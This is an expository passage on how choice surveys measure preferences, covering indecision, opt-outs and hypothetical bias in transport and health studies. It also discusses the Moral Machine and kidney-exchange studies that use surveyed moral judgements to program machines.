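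*Limited discrimination.* People can also hesitate when a right answer exists. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, paid people to judge which of two lines was longer. One line can be longer than another even if nobody can see the difference, so people's doubts about length don't show whether a ranking exists. Someone comparing two routes may likewise have a complete ranking but be unable to tell at a glance which route is higher in it. This explanation works best for options that are nearly equal. It works less well for Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, who were most often unsure about gambles with very different payoffs, although they may still have valued those gambles almost equally.

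None of these explanations accounts for all the results. The most reasonable conclusion is that some people can't rank some pairs of options, even simple ones with real money at stake, but that such pairs are a small minority when people compare two simple gambles.

### What "neither" means in a survey

Many applied surveys do include an opt-out, which an analyst usually treats as one more option with its own utility. Suppose the commuter may also work from home, and that this has a utility of −5.5, the same as route B. Route A has −5.0, as before. The logit model then predicts these shares:

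| What the survey offers | Route A | Route B | Home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A or home | 62% | – | 38% |
| Route A, route B or home | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| The same, with both routes 10 minutes faster | 55% | 33% | 12% |

In this model, people stay at home because they prefer it to either route. Offering a second route or making both routes faster can only reduce the number who stay.

By contrast, a respondent who stays at home because she can't choose between the routes would take route A if it were the only one offered. Making both routes 10 minutes faster wouldn't help her decide, because she would still have to weigh the same 15-minute difference in travel time against the same difference in price.

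Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling that fits this pattern. He went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't choose and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one available. Adding a second encyclopedia made him more likely to buy nothing, which no random utility model allows if buying nothing is treated as another option with its own fixed utility.

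A survey could look for such people by sometimes showing one option with the opt-out and sometimes two. But people can also tick the opt-out for other reasons. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) draws on psychology and philosophy to list several reasons for not choosing. Two options may seem too similar, neither may be good enough, or both may be so attractive that giving one up is unpleasant. A single utility for the opt-out captures only the case in which neither is good enough. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) is one attempt to include difficult decisions in a logit model.

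The option "keep what I have" is even harder to interpret. A patient may choose it because she prefers her present treatment, or because she can't tell which treatment is better and so won't switch. The analyst will record a preference for the present treatment in both cases. A health service that uses the estimate may then expect patients to resist a new treatment that many of them would accept if their doctor recommended it.

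Choosing "no device" in the heart-failure survey is similarly ambiguous. Patients who chose it after the corrective message may have come to prefer life without a device, or they may have become less sure which device to take.

### "Cannot decide" and "How sure are you?"

To separate these cases, a survey would need to offer "neither", "equally good" and "I cannot decide" as different answers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues recommend an "I don't know" answer for surveys as well as experiments, and suggest letting respondents return to those questions after time to think. Their later choices would be more evidence about their preferences. Some surveys about who should receive a donated kidney offer a coin flip instead, which doesn't distinguish a tie from an inability to choose.

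The laboratory results give some idea of how people would use such answers. Nearly everyone can recognize an exact tie between identical options. Most people will name a preference most of the time, even when they can decline without penalty, so a survey that adds "I cannot decide" may lose few answers if its questions are simple, though it may lose half of them if the questions are complicated. The split over the two unknown amounts suggests that respondents need an explanation of the difference between "the same" and "I don't know" before they start.

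Other surveys keep the forced choice and also ask how certain the respondent is, often on a scale from 0 to 10. This loses no answers, but a low rating is as ambiguous as a report that a question was difficult. The respondent may also doubt the description, or not know what she would do if the choice were real. An analyst who gives uncertain answers less weight treats all these doubts as noise. Ratings are more informative when the survey varies the price in small steps, as Cubitt and colleagues did with sure amounts of money. If a commuter is uncertain only when saving 15 minutes costs about 3 euros, she has a fairly definite price. If she is uncertain at every price from 2 to 4 euros, the analyst can report that range.

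Ranges make it hard for a government to decide who is worse off or whom to compensate. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that when preferences are incomplete, any procedure that still ranks everyone's well-being needs a value judgement to settle the cases those preferences leave unranked. Suppose a road closure delays two commuters by 15 minutes each. One values the loss at exactly 3 euros, and the other can't narrow it down further than 2 to 4 euros. Paying the second commuter 4 euros leaves her no worse off by any value in her range. Paying her 3 euros treats the two alike, and paying her 2 euros saves public money. Her survey answers, even if honest and complete, don't determine which amount is right.

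## Survey answers compared with actual behaviour

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people choose in a survey and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. Even a commuter who knows how much she would pay to save 15 minutes may give a different amount in a survey, because she doesn't have to pay the toll. The difference can go either way, though some researchers use the term only when people overstate what they would pay. With travel time, people often understate it.

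### Ways to make the comparison

Researchers can survey people and then observe what the same people do. This design shows how often a survey correctly predicts an individual's behaviour. However, people may stick to a choice because they remember announcing it, those who agree to a follow-up may be unusually conscientious, and the real option never quite matches the description.

To isolate the effect of real stakes, researchers give some participants an ordinary survey and others the same questions with binding answers. As in the laboratory experiments, researchers then draw one question at random, and anyone in the binding version who chose coffee for $8 in that question has to buy it. If participants are randomly assigned to the two versions, any systematic difference in their answers is due to the real stakes. This method works only for things a researcher can provide, which rules out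 road bypasses and most medical treatments.

Researchers can also forecast what people will do and later compare the forecast with what they did, which tests what a planner wants to know. McFadden's team did this with BART, although they based their forecast on real journeys rather than survey answers. However, a forecast of a total can be right because opposite errors cancel out, and a wrong forecast usually has several possible explanations.

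Survey answers can match behaviour even when people don't have a complete ranking of the options. Suppose a fast route saves 15 minutes and costs 3 euros extra, and each traveller can value the time saved no more precisely than 2 to 4 euros, so none of them prefers either route. If they always take the faster route when in doubt, both in the survey and on the road, the survey predicts every traveller's choice correctly. If they toss a coin both times, the survey gets the overall share right but about half of the individual choices wrong.

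Disagreement between survey answers and actual choices doesn't prove bias either. Random error alone will make some people choose differently the second time, as it does with repeated questions, even if they treat the survey exactly like a real trip.

### What the reviews found

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies. Stated amounts averaged 2.6 times actual ones, but the median ratio was only 1.35. A few extreme results therefore account for much of economists' earlier belief that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. The overstatement tended to be smaller when people chose between options or answered yes or no than when they named an amount.

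The most thorough review of hypothetical bias in choice experiments has two parts. The first, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and Rose, 2021), found mixed evidence on how common the bias is, how large it is and which way it goes. Health studies often found negligible bias, studies of transport and consumer goods usually found significant bias, and environmental studies had conflicting results.

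These results depend on what researchers compared the surveys with. In the second part, Haghani and colleagues sort the comparisons by how realistic the other set of choices was:

| Compared with | Example for route choice | Number of studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental choices with some real consequences | A driving simulator with real tolls | 39 |
| Staged choices in a realistic setting | Driving one's own car on trips the researcher specifies | 7 |
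| Real choices that people report or know someone is recording | A GPS device in the car | 16 |
| Real choices observed without influencing people | Mobile phone records | 7 |

*Stated choices and simulated experiences* (Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) breaks down 57 of these studies by field. All ten health studies belong in the third row of the table, while most of the environmental and consumer studies belong in the first. Health surveys may therefore look better partly because researchers have tested them differently. The four transport studies in the last row all used the same dataset, so together they provide little more evidence than one study would.

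### Why trade-offs hold up better than forecasts

Across these fields, many of the studies in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* show bias in people's total willingness to pay for an option and in the *opt-in rate*, the share of people who take it up. They show no bias in the trade-offs between attributes once the analyst corrects for scale. The logit model can explain this pattern.

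Analysts usually add a *constant* to the utility of a new option to capture how much people like or dislike it apart from its described attributes. Suppose a new toll road saves 15 minutes and costs 2 euros, and commuters have the usual coefficients of −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per euro. In a survey, they like the idea of a new road, which adds a constant of 0.5. When they have to pay, the constant falls to zero. Real choices may also be noisier, for instance because people are late or have a child in the car, and this noise could halve the scale.

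| | Survey | Real choices | Real choices at half the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share taking the toll road | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| Most they would pay for the toll road | 4 euros | 3 euros | 3 euros |
| Value of an hour | 12 euros | 12 euros | 12 euros |

The constant raises total willingness to pay by 0.5/0.50 = 1 euro, but it doesn't affect the ratio of the time and price coefficients. A change of scale affects the opt-in rate but not total willingness to pay or this ratio.

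If the bias affects only the constant and the scale, a ministry can use the survey to value travel time but shouldn't rely on it to forecast how many people will use the toll road. But Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014), in *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments*, summarise four earlier comparisons in which real choices tended to imply a higher value of time than survey answers did. Neither kind of bias can produce that difference.

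One possible explanation is that drivers misjudge how much time a toll road saves. Suppose a driver pays 4 euros to save what she thinks is 20 minutes but is really 10. An analyst who uses the accurate travel times will conclude that she values an hour at 24 euros or more, but her choice shows only that she values it at 12 euros or more. A survey that states the time saved could then reflect her preferences more accurately than her behaviour does, though her behaviour would still be better for predicting traffic.

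### Sydney drivers and their GPS records

Most studies compare averages, which can't show how many people behave differently from their answers. Fifer and colleagues looked at individuals, tracking 148 Sydney drivers by GPS for ten weeks. For the first five weeks they only recorded the driving. They then gave each driver a sum of money and deducted a charge for every kilometre. The charge started at 20 cents for drivers aged 17 to 30 and 15 cents for older drivers, and also depended on speeding and night driving. A driver who changed nothing would use up the whole sum, but one who drove fewer kilometres or drove more safely could keep what was left.

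The same people took an online survey about the same charges. In each question they could keep their current trips or pick one of two alternatives with a lower charge and, for example, fewer kilometres or less speeding. About half took the survey before the GPS study and the rest after it.

Fifer and colleagues compared drivers' survey answers with GPS records of their driving. They checked whether the same drivers cut their driving in the survey and in the GPS record, whether the changes a driver made were worthwhile according to her survey answers, and whether the fitted model gave those changes a probability of at least 50 percent. Depending on the measure and the cut-off, between one in five and one in two drivers gave survey answers that didn't match their behaviour.

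These figures probably overstate the bias. Fifer and colleagues assume that every change in driving was a response to the charges, so a driver who spent a week at home with flu would appear to have cut her trips to save money. Some mismatch would also occur without any bias, because people answer inconsistently. In the Australian medicines survey, 23 percent of respondents changed their answer to a repeated question. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but ordinary inconsistency might account for the one driver in five.

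One of the measures is also hard to interpret. A driver who pays 15 cents a kilometre and cuts her driving from 1,000 to 600 kilometres gives up trips worth less than 15 cents a kilometre to her and keeps those worth more. Fifer and colleagues divide the $90 she pays by the original 1,000 kilometres and treat the result, 9 cents, as her value of a kilometre, although it doesn't measure the value of either the trips she kept or those she gave up.

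### The same five trips in a simulator

Fayyaz and colleagues had more control over the options. They asked 74 people in Sydney to choose between two routes to work in five questions. The motorway always took six minutes and cost 1, 2 or 3 Australian dollars. The urban road was free but had four sets of traffic lights and could take from 4 to 12 minutes. The question listed five equally likely times for it.

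Participants answered these questions in an online survey and also in a laboratory, where they had to drive the route they chose in a simulator built from a real car. In the laboratory, each started with $60 in a jar of one-dollar coins and watched the experimenter remove coins whenever they chose the motorway. If they chose the urban road, they drew a card that determined how long the trip would take. Shorter trips let them go home earlier, so their choices affected their own time as well as their money.

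People chose the motorway in 36 percent of cases in the survey and 26 percent in the simulator. In a simple logit model, the constant for the motorway was 0.54 lower in the simulator, and each dollar of toll lowered utility by 0.81, so people behaved as if the motorway were worth about 67 cents less once they had to pay. This shift alone would reduce the survey share from 36 percent to about 25 percent, which accounts for the whole difference.

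It is less clear whether the value of time also changed. Fayyaz and colleagues found no significant difference and point to their small sample. But in their most detailed model, which divides people into two groups, a minute weighed 76 percent as much in the simulator as in the survey, and a dollar only 32 percent as much. Dividing the weight of time by the weight of money makes an hour worth 2.4 times as much in the simulator, or about $80 instead of $34 for one of the groups. The paper gives $45 for the simulator, which comes from averaging the survey and simulator weights before dividing.

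Neither $80 nor $45 is reliable, because every toll was between $1 and $3. That range makes it hard to distinguish people who hate paying any toll but care little about its size from people who care moderately about every dollar. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend including a toll of zero in future experiments. Their study is good evidence that real stakes made the toll road less popular, but weak evidence that the trade-off between time and money stayed the same.

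The order of the two tasks also mattered. Those who took the survey first chose the motorway 34 percent of the time in the survey and 22 percent in the simulator. For those who started in the simulator, the figures were 39 and 33 percent. Experience may have brought their survey answers closer to their paid choices, although their choices were also more random in both tasks. The simulator also left out one important consequence of drawing a 12-minute trip, which was being late for work.

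### Predicting who will accept a test or treatment

In health research, *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled six studies that compared predictions with what the same people did. The choices included hepatitis B vaccination, chlamydia testing and treatment for sleep apnoea. The following table adds up the counts from these studies.

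| | Took it up | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey predicted yes | 565 | 135 | 700 |
| Survey predicted no | 73 | 71 | 144 |
| Total | 638 | 206 | 844 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people who took up the service whose choice the survey predicted correctly, here 565/638, or 89 percent. *Specificity* is the same share among those who did not take it up, 71/206, or 34 percent. Quaife and colleagues, who allow for differences between the studies, estimate sensitivity at 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81 to 92) and specificity at 34 percent (23 to 46).

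The surveys predicted 636 of the 844 choices correctly, or 75 percent. Predicting yes for everyone, without a survey, would have been correct 638 times. The surveys did provide some information about individuals, though only a modest amount. Of the people they predicted would say yes, 81 percent did, but so did 51 percent of those they predicted would say no.

Whether a survey predicts uptake more reliably than refusal depends on how popular the service is. Quaife and colleagues conclude that predictions of uptake are reliable and predictions of refusal are not, but a study of health checks in British pharmacies found the opposite. Of the people predicted to have a check, 34 percent did so, while 90 percent of predicted refusals were correct. The survey overestimated total uptake, predicting 69 percent when 27 percent had the check. The chlamydia survey underestimated uptake, predicting that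 81 percent of women would take the test when 96 percent did. A health service therefore can't correct its forecast by always subtracting the same amount.

Follow-up was also weak in two of the studies, which had data on the real choices of only about a quarter of those who took the survey. If people who accept a treatment are easier to trace, the surveys will seem to predict better than they do. Quaife and colleagues also name incomplete preferences as a possible cause of hypothetical bias, but their counts can't show how often that happens, because a parent who couldn't decide about a vaccine and one who changed her mind would both be counted as wrong predictions.

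The review covered studies up to August 2015. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025) have since published another meta-analysis on the same question, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*. Individual tests have also become larger. For *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, researchers recruited 1,200 people for surveys about flu vaccination and another 1,200 for surveys about bowel cancer screening, and randomly varied how many options each question offered. This design can help show whether a survey predicts better when it offers as many options as the real decision does.

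### When people have a reason to answer truthfully

In 2007 the economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued, in Fifer and colleagues' summary, that people have a reason to reveal their true preferences if they care about the results and believe their answers will influence what happens. A question that meets these conditions is called *consequential*. A respondent who thinks nobody will act on the survey loses nothing by ticking a box at random. Later researchers added another condition, that respondents believe they may really have to pay.

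The second belief matters because people can have a reason to exaggerate even when their answers count. Suppose a company asks commuters whether they would use a new toll road. Saying yes makes the road more likely to be built, and anyone who says yes can still take the free road after the toll road opens. People who only want the option will therefore say yes, which raises the constant and the predicted traffic. If commuters suspect that the company will use their answers to set the toll, they have the opposite incentive and should appear reluctant to pay.

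People have less reason to misstate their preferences in a yes-or-no vote on a bypass that everyone would pay for through taxes. If more yes votes make the bypass more likely, voting yes makes sense only for people who want it at that price. Adding a third option weakens the incentive to answer truthfully, as it does in elections. A commuter who likes a tunnel best but thinks it has no chance may do better to choose the bypass.

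In a choice survey with a dozen questions, a respondent also can't tell how her answers will combine to affect the decision. Carrying out one of her choices, drawn at random, solves this problem, but incentives to answer truthfully help only if she has a preference to report.

### Warnings, ratings and promises

When researchers can't make the choices real, they can try to get people to answer as if they were. One method is *cheap talk*, a short script before the questions warning that people's survey answers often differ from their behaviour and asking them to choose carefully. Fifer and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mixed. In their own study, a randomly chosen half of the drivers saw such a script. It had little effect by itself, and it had less effect on drivers who had already been through the GPS study. But among drivers who saw it, those who were certain of their answers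 were usually less biased.

Certainty ratings are useful here because people who are unsure of an answer may be less likely to act on it. In two donation studies that Fifer and colleagues cite, correcting for uncertainty brought survey answers into line with real donations; one study dropped every answer with a certainty below 8 out of 10. On most measures, Sydney drivers whose ratings averaged at least 8 were also less likely to show bias. However, researchers can't assign certainty at random, and these drivers may simply have had more settled habits. Researchers also favour cut-offs of 7 or 8 because these have matched real behaviour in the past, but they may not suit a new product.

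Other researchers ask respondents to swear an oath to answer honestly, remind them of their budget and of the option to choose nothing, or tell them that policymakers will use the results. Haghani and colleagues judge that these methods generally reduce the bias, though results vary somewhat, and recommend that every choice experiment include at least one.

That advice is reasonable where people are likely to overstate what they would pay, but many of these remedies assume that they do. If the researchers in the chlamydia study had counted every uncertain yes as a no, their forecast would have been even further below the true uptake. A lower willingness to pay after a warning doesn't show that the warning worked either, since it may have made people too cautious, and only a comparison with real choices can show whether it did.

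Analysts can combine survey answers with data on real choices, if they have any. In the toll-road example, the survey predicts that 73 percent of commuters will use the road. If 62 percent use it in the first month, lowering the constant by 0.5 corrects the forecast and leaves the value of an hour at 12 euros. Analysts can't make this correction before the road opens, when the forecast matters most. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest adjusting survey estimates using simulator trips with real tolls. That would work if people treat a toll in a simulator like one on a real road, which their experiment could not test.

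## Surveys of moral choices for machines

Researchers can't attach real consequences to questions about who should live, as they can when they charge real tolls in a driving simulator. Some computer scientists still use such questions to decide how machines should act, because they think people affected by a self-driving car or an organ-matching program should have a say in what it does. It therefore matters whether respondents had a view on each question and whether they wanted the machine to act on it.

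### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors had to choose between two outcomes of a crash in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories. The visitors found the site themselves, and most were men in their twenties or thirties with some college education.

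The survey varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each visitor faced 13 dilemmas, two for each attribute of the characters and one at random.

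Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with the *average marginal component effect*, a standard measure in political scientists' conjoint surveys. For age, it is the share of cases in which people spared the younger characters minus the share in which they spared the older ones, averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49, so people spared the younger characters about 75 percent of the time and the older ones about 25 percent. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger.

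An advantage of the measure over the logit model is that the analyst can compare shares without assuming anything about utility, because a computer assigns the other attributes at random and they balance out. But an average over people and situations may not describe what most people want.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose a survey asks five respondents a series of questions about whether a car should spare a child or an adult, and in each question each pedestrian has either a green or a red light. Two respondents always spare the child. The other three spare whoever is crossing on green, or the adult if both pedestrians have the same light.

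| Child's light | Adult's light | Two respondents spare | Three respondents spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Green | Child | Adult |
| Green | Red | Child | Child |
| Red | Green | Child | Adult |
| Red | Red | Child | Adult |

If the four situations are equally common, the first two respondents always spare the child and the other three do so a quarter of the time. The child survives in (2 × 100 + 3 × 25)/5 = 55 percent of cases, and the average effect is 10 percentage points in the child's favour. But when the pedestrians differ only in age, three of the five respondents would spare the adult.

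Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik made this objection in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022). The average effect combines how many people favour a feature with how strongly they favour it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak opposing ones. For instance, political scientists had often read a positive effect for women candidates as evidence that most voters prefer women.

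Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that the average effect is worth knowing because it measures how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. They think the intensity of a preference should count, because a voter who cares little about a candidate's gender will usually vote on other grounds.

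This is a good defence for elections if the survey shows a realistic mix of candidates, but it helps less with the car. The same five people produce an effect of 20 points against the child if the two lights in the example always match, and 40 points in the child's favour if they always differ. The Moral Machine drew its crashes at random, and nobody claims that they resemble the mix of crashes on real roads. An effect as large as 0.49 is unlikely to come from a small minority, but we can learn little from the smaller effects, such as those for gender and fitness, about what most people would choose when everything else is equal.

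### People who want equal treatment

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected to the forced choice. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they let people say that the car should treat two kinds of person equally. People overwhelmingly chose this answer and wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had also ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age in 2017.

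The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose 70 of 100 people want cars to ignore age and the other 30 want them to spare the young. In a forced choice, the 30 always spare the younger person. If 45 of the 70 also do so, because they have to choose someone and feel slightly sorrier for the young, the split is 75 to 25, as in the Moral Machine. The analyst would report a strong preference for sparing the young in a population where most people want cars to ignore age.

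Awad and colleagues defended their method in a reply published alongside the criticism, and there is a reasonable case for it. "Treat them equally" doesn't specify where a car with failed brakes should go, and a rule such as "never swerve" or "choose at random" still needs a justification. People may also endorse equality as a general principle and abandon it when they see a particular child in the road. But that would show only that the two kinds of question measure different things, not that a programmer should use the answer about the particular child.

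Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that two research teams trained models on the Moral Machine data to predict the judgements of individuals and groups.

### Survey weights in a kidney exchange

Kidney allocation is a more realistic case, because computer programs already help to match donors with patients. In a *kidney exchange*, each patient has a willing donor whose kidney is unsuitable for them, and a program searches for swaps that give as many patients as possible a suitable kidney. Often several sets of swaps produce the same number of transplants, so there has to be some way to choose between them.

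*Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a survey of people's moral choices. According to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), 289 people each judged all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy apart from the kidneys or had skin cancer in remission.

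Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into weights with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is the logit model for two options. A patient's weight is exp(V) in the earlier notation, so a patient with a weight of 4 is chosen over one with a weight of 1 in 4/(4 + 1) = 80 percent of choices. The program then used the weights to choose among the sets of swaps.

In simulations, the weights changed which kinds of patient received a kidney, but their exact values mattered little as long as the ranking of patients stayed the same. Errors in the scale should therefore matter little, since the scale changes the sizes of the weights but not their order. However, if two sets of swaps differ only in whether patient i or patient j gets a kidney, the program always picks the patient with the higher weight, whether 51 or 95 percent of respondents favoured that patient. Respondents who found a pair too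 close to call could therefore determine which patient the program always favours, even if they had picked at random.

### What happens when people can flip a coin

For the first study in *Indecision Modeling*, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Both groups answered the same 15 questions, but only one group could also choose to "flip a coin". On each question, the same patient got more votes in both groups, and the table calls that patient the majority patient.

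| | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Majority patient's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, 275 flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither dropping the coin flips nor splitting them evenly reproduces the forced-choice result, in which 83 percent chose the majority patient. Dropping them would work if the people who flipped would otherwise have voted like everyone else, 89 percent of whom chose the majority patient. An even split would work if the people who flipped had no leaning. To match the forced result, about 195 of the 275 flips, or 71 percent, would have to go to the majority patient. People who would rather flip a coin therefore seem to lean the same way as people who choose, but less strongly.

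McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of handling the flips at the 1 percent level. Their test compares votes, which are not independent because each person cast 15 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

On the tenth question, 54 of 60 people in the forced-choice group picked the same patient. In the group that could also flip a coin, 35 of 62 people did so and only 22 picked that patient. For the two groups to agree, almost all of the 35 would have had to pick that patient if forced to choose. On the fourth question, the forced-choice group was much more divided (42 to 18), yet only nine people in the other group flipped a coin. So people sometimes flip a coin even when they can tell which patient they favour.

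McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that suggests a reason. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Respondents overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They evidently noticed the difference and knew which patient it favored, but didn't think one drink should decide who lives. The explanation is probably fairness rather than an inability to compare the patients, although the case resembles the small-improvement test in that a slight advantage doesn't settle the choice. A forced-choice survey would record a strong preference against the heavier drinker.

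### Five reasons for flipping a coin

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to work out people's reasons from their answers. They assumed each respondent assigns every patient a utility and has a threshold, and wrote down five rules for when such a person flips a coin.

| Name of the model | The person flips a coin when |
| --- | --- |
| Min-δ | The patients' utilities are too close together |
| Max-δ | The patients' utilities are too far apart |
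| Min-U | Neither patient's utility is high enough |
| Max-U | Both patients' utilities are high |
| Dom | Neither patient is better on every attribute by a large enough margin |

Each rule gives a score to the three possible answers, and a logit formula turns the scores into probabilities. In Min-δ, the score for choosing patient i is u(i) − u(j), the score for choosing patient j is u(j) − u(i), and the score for the coin is the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the chance of flipping is

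exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(u(i) − u(j)) + exp(u(j) − u(i)))

This is 58 percent when the patients have equal utility, 47 percent when the gap is 1 and 12 percent when it is 3.

In a second study, the researchers showed new respondents 40 random pairs of patients each. Of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin and passed the attention checks, 106 flipped at least once. The researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Min-δ gave the best predictions for 29 people and Max-U for 22. A small neural network, a flexible model that doesn't represent any particular reason for flipping, was best for 30. Other models were best for the remaining 25. Max-δ was best for 11 of these, even though a large difference in utility should make the choice easier.

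The differences between the models were small. For the typical person, Max-U assigned a geometric average probability of about 44 percent to the answers she chose, compared with 41 percent for the standard logit model and 33 percent for guessing among three answers. Twenty answers per person are too few to identify anyone's reasons with confidence, but the common assumption that people hesitate only when two options are nearly equal does not seem to fit everyone.

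Of the five models, Dom comes closest to the idea that people can't rank some pairs, and it wasn't the best fit for anyone in the coin group. This is only weak evidence against incomparability, because Dom is an extreme version of it. A respondent who follows Dom hesitates between a 25-year-old who has two drinks a day and a 70-year-old who has one, since neither patient is better on every attribute. A respondent with a range of acceptable trade-offs, like the traveller who values an hour at 8 to 16 euros, would choose the younger patient if every trade-off in her range favoured him, but none of the five models describes such a respondent.

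### The same patients on different days

A survey that asks each person once can't show whether they would answer differently next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the second and larger study, which analysed answers from 52 people, these pairs appeared twice per session.

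The researchers counted how often people departed from their own most frequent answer. In the second study, this happened about 1 percent of the time for the three easy pairs, on which nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 percent for the three hard ones. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 18 percent for controversial cases across both studies, though the rate was 10 to 14 percent for the four pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

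People are a little less consistent than these figures suggest. Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would usually give one answer more often than the other, so she would depart from her most frequent answer only about 41 percent of the time, not 50. Two answers from the same person can also differ more often than either departs from her most frequent one. Given how much people varied, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to a hard question would differ about a fifth of the time. That is close to the 23 percent of Australians who changed their answer about medicines within a single survey, so letting days pass between answers may add little inconsistency.

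Haste doesn't seem to explain why people's answers varied. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average) than over those that matched it (9 to 10 seconds). Boerstler and colleagues also used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each person's weights for the attributes, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients had similar total scores. A random utility model predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if people couldn't rank patients whose advantages roughly offset each other.

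The hard questions are also the most useful ones for programming a machine. A survey is unnecessary when one patient has the stronger claim to a kidney on every count. To learn how people weigh years of life against years on the waiting list, researchers have to ask about patients whose claims are nearly equal, and the answers to those questions are the least reliable.

### Changing minds or making mistakes

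Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* with more people and eight attributes per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. These 404 departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were steadiest for the two pairs in which all but one attribute favoured the same patient.

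The researchers also asked whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for thousands of new pairs. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12. Most people's way of deciding therefore changed only slightly over two weeks.

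They then divided people at the median by how stable their answers were and by how stable their fitted models were. People in the group that was stable on both tended to rely more and more on the attribute they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could mean they had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired and had stopped reading the other attributes. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, but a program should follow the later answers if people had worked out what mattered to them and the earlier answers if they were tired.

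Programs trained on the answers had prediction error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the type of program, for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Much of this gap would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. If one person departs from her favourite answer 5 percent of the time and another does so 20 percent of the time, a program that always predicts each person's favourite will make 15 percentage points more errors for the second person.

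Prediction errors that grew over time would be better evidence of changing preferences. For the people who were unstable on both measures, predictions did get worse the more questions there were between the training data and the choices being predicted. This decline was significant for three of the four sessions used to train the models. But the researchers had put people in this group partly because models fitted to their different sessions disagreed, so we would expect some decline.

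### How people explain their choices

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans and asked them to explain their decisions, using two of the hard pairs from the earlier stability study. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Many ignored small differences.

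A linear model misrepresents respondents who care whether a patient has dependents but not how many. Suppose a respondent gives one point to any patient with one or two dependents and no points to a patient with none. A straight line fitted to these scores gives half a point for each dependent. The model then underestimates how much the first dependent matters to her and wrongly predicts that she prefers patients with two dependents to patients with one.

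People could also use the same attribute for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others thought patients should be held responsible for past behaviour. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker in a survey, so their choices would produce similar coefficients for drinking. They might disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking years ago, but an ordinary survey about past drinking wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

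Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Some said they might decide differently with more information about the patients. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

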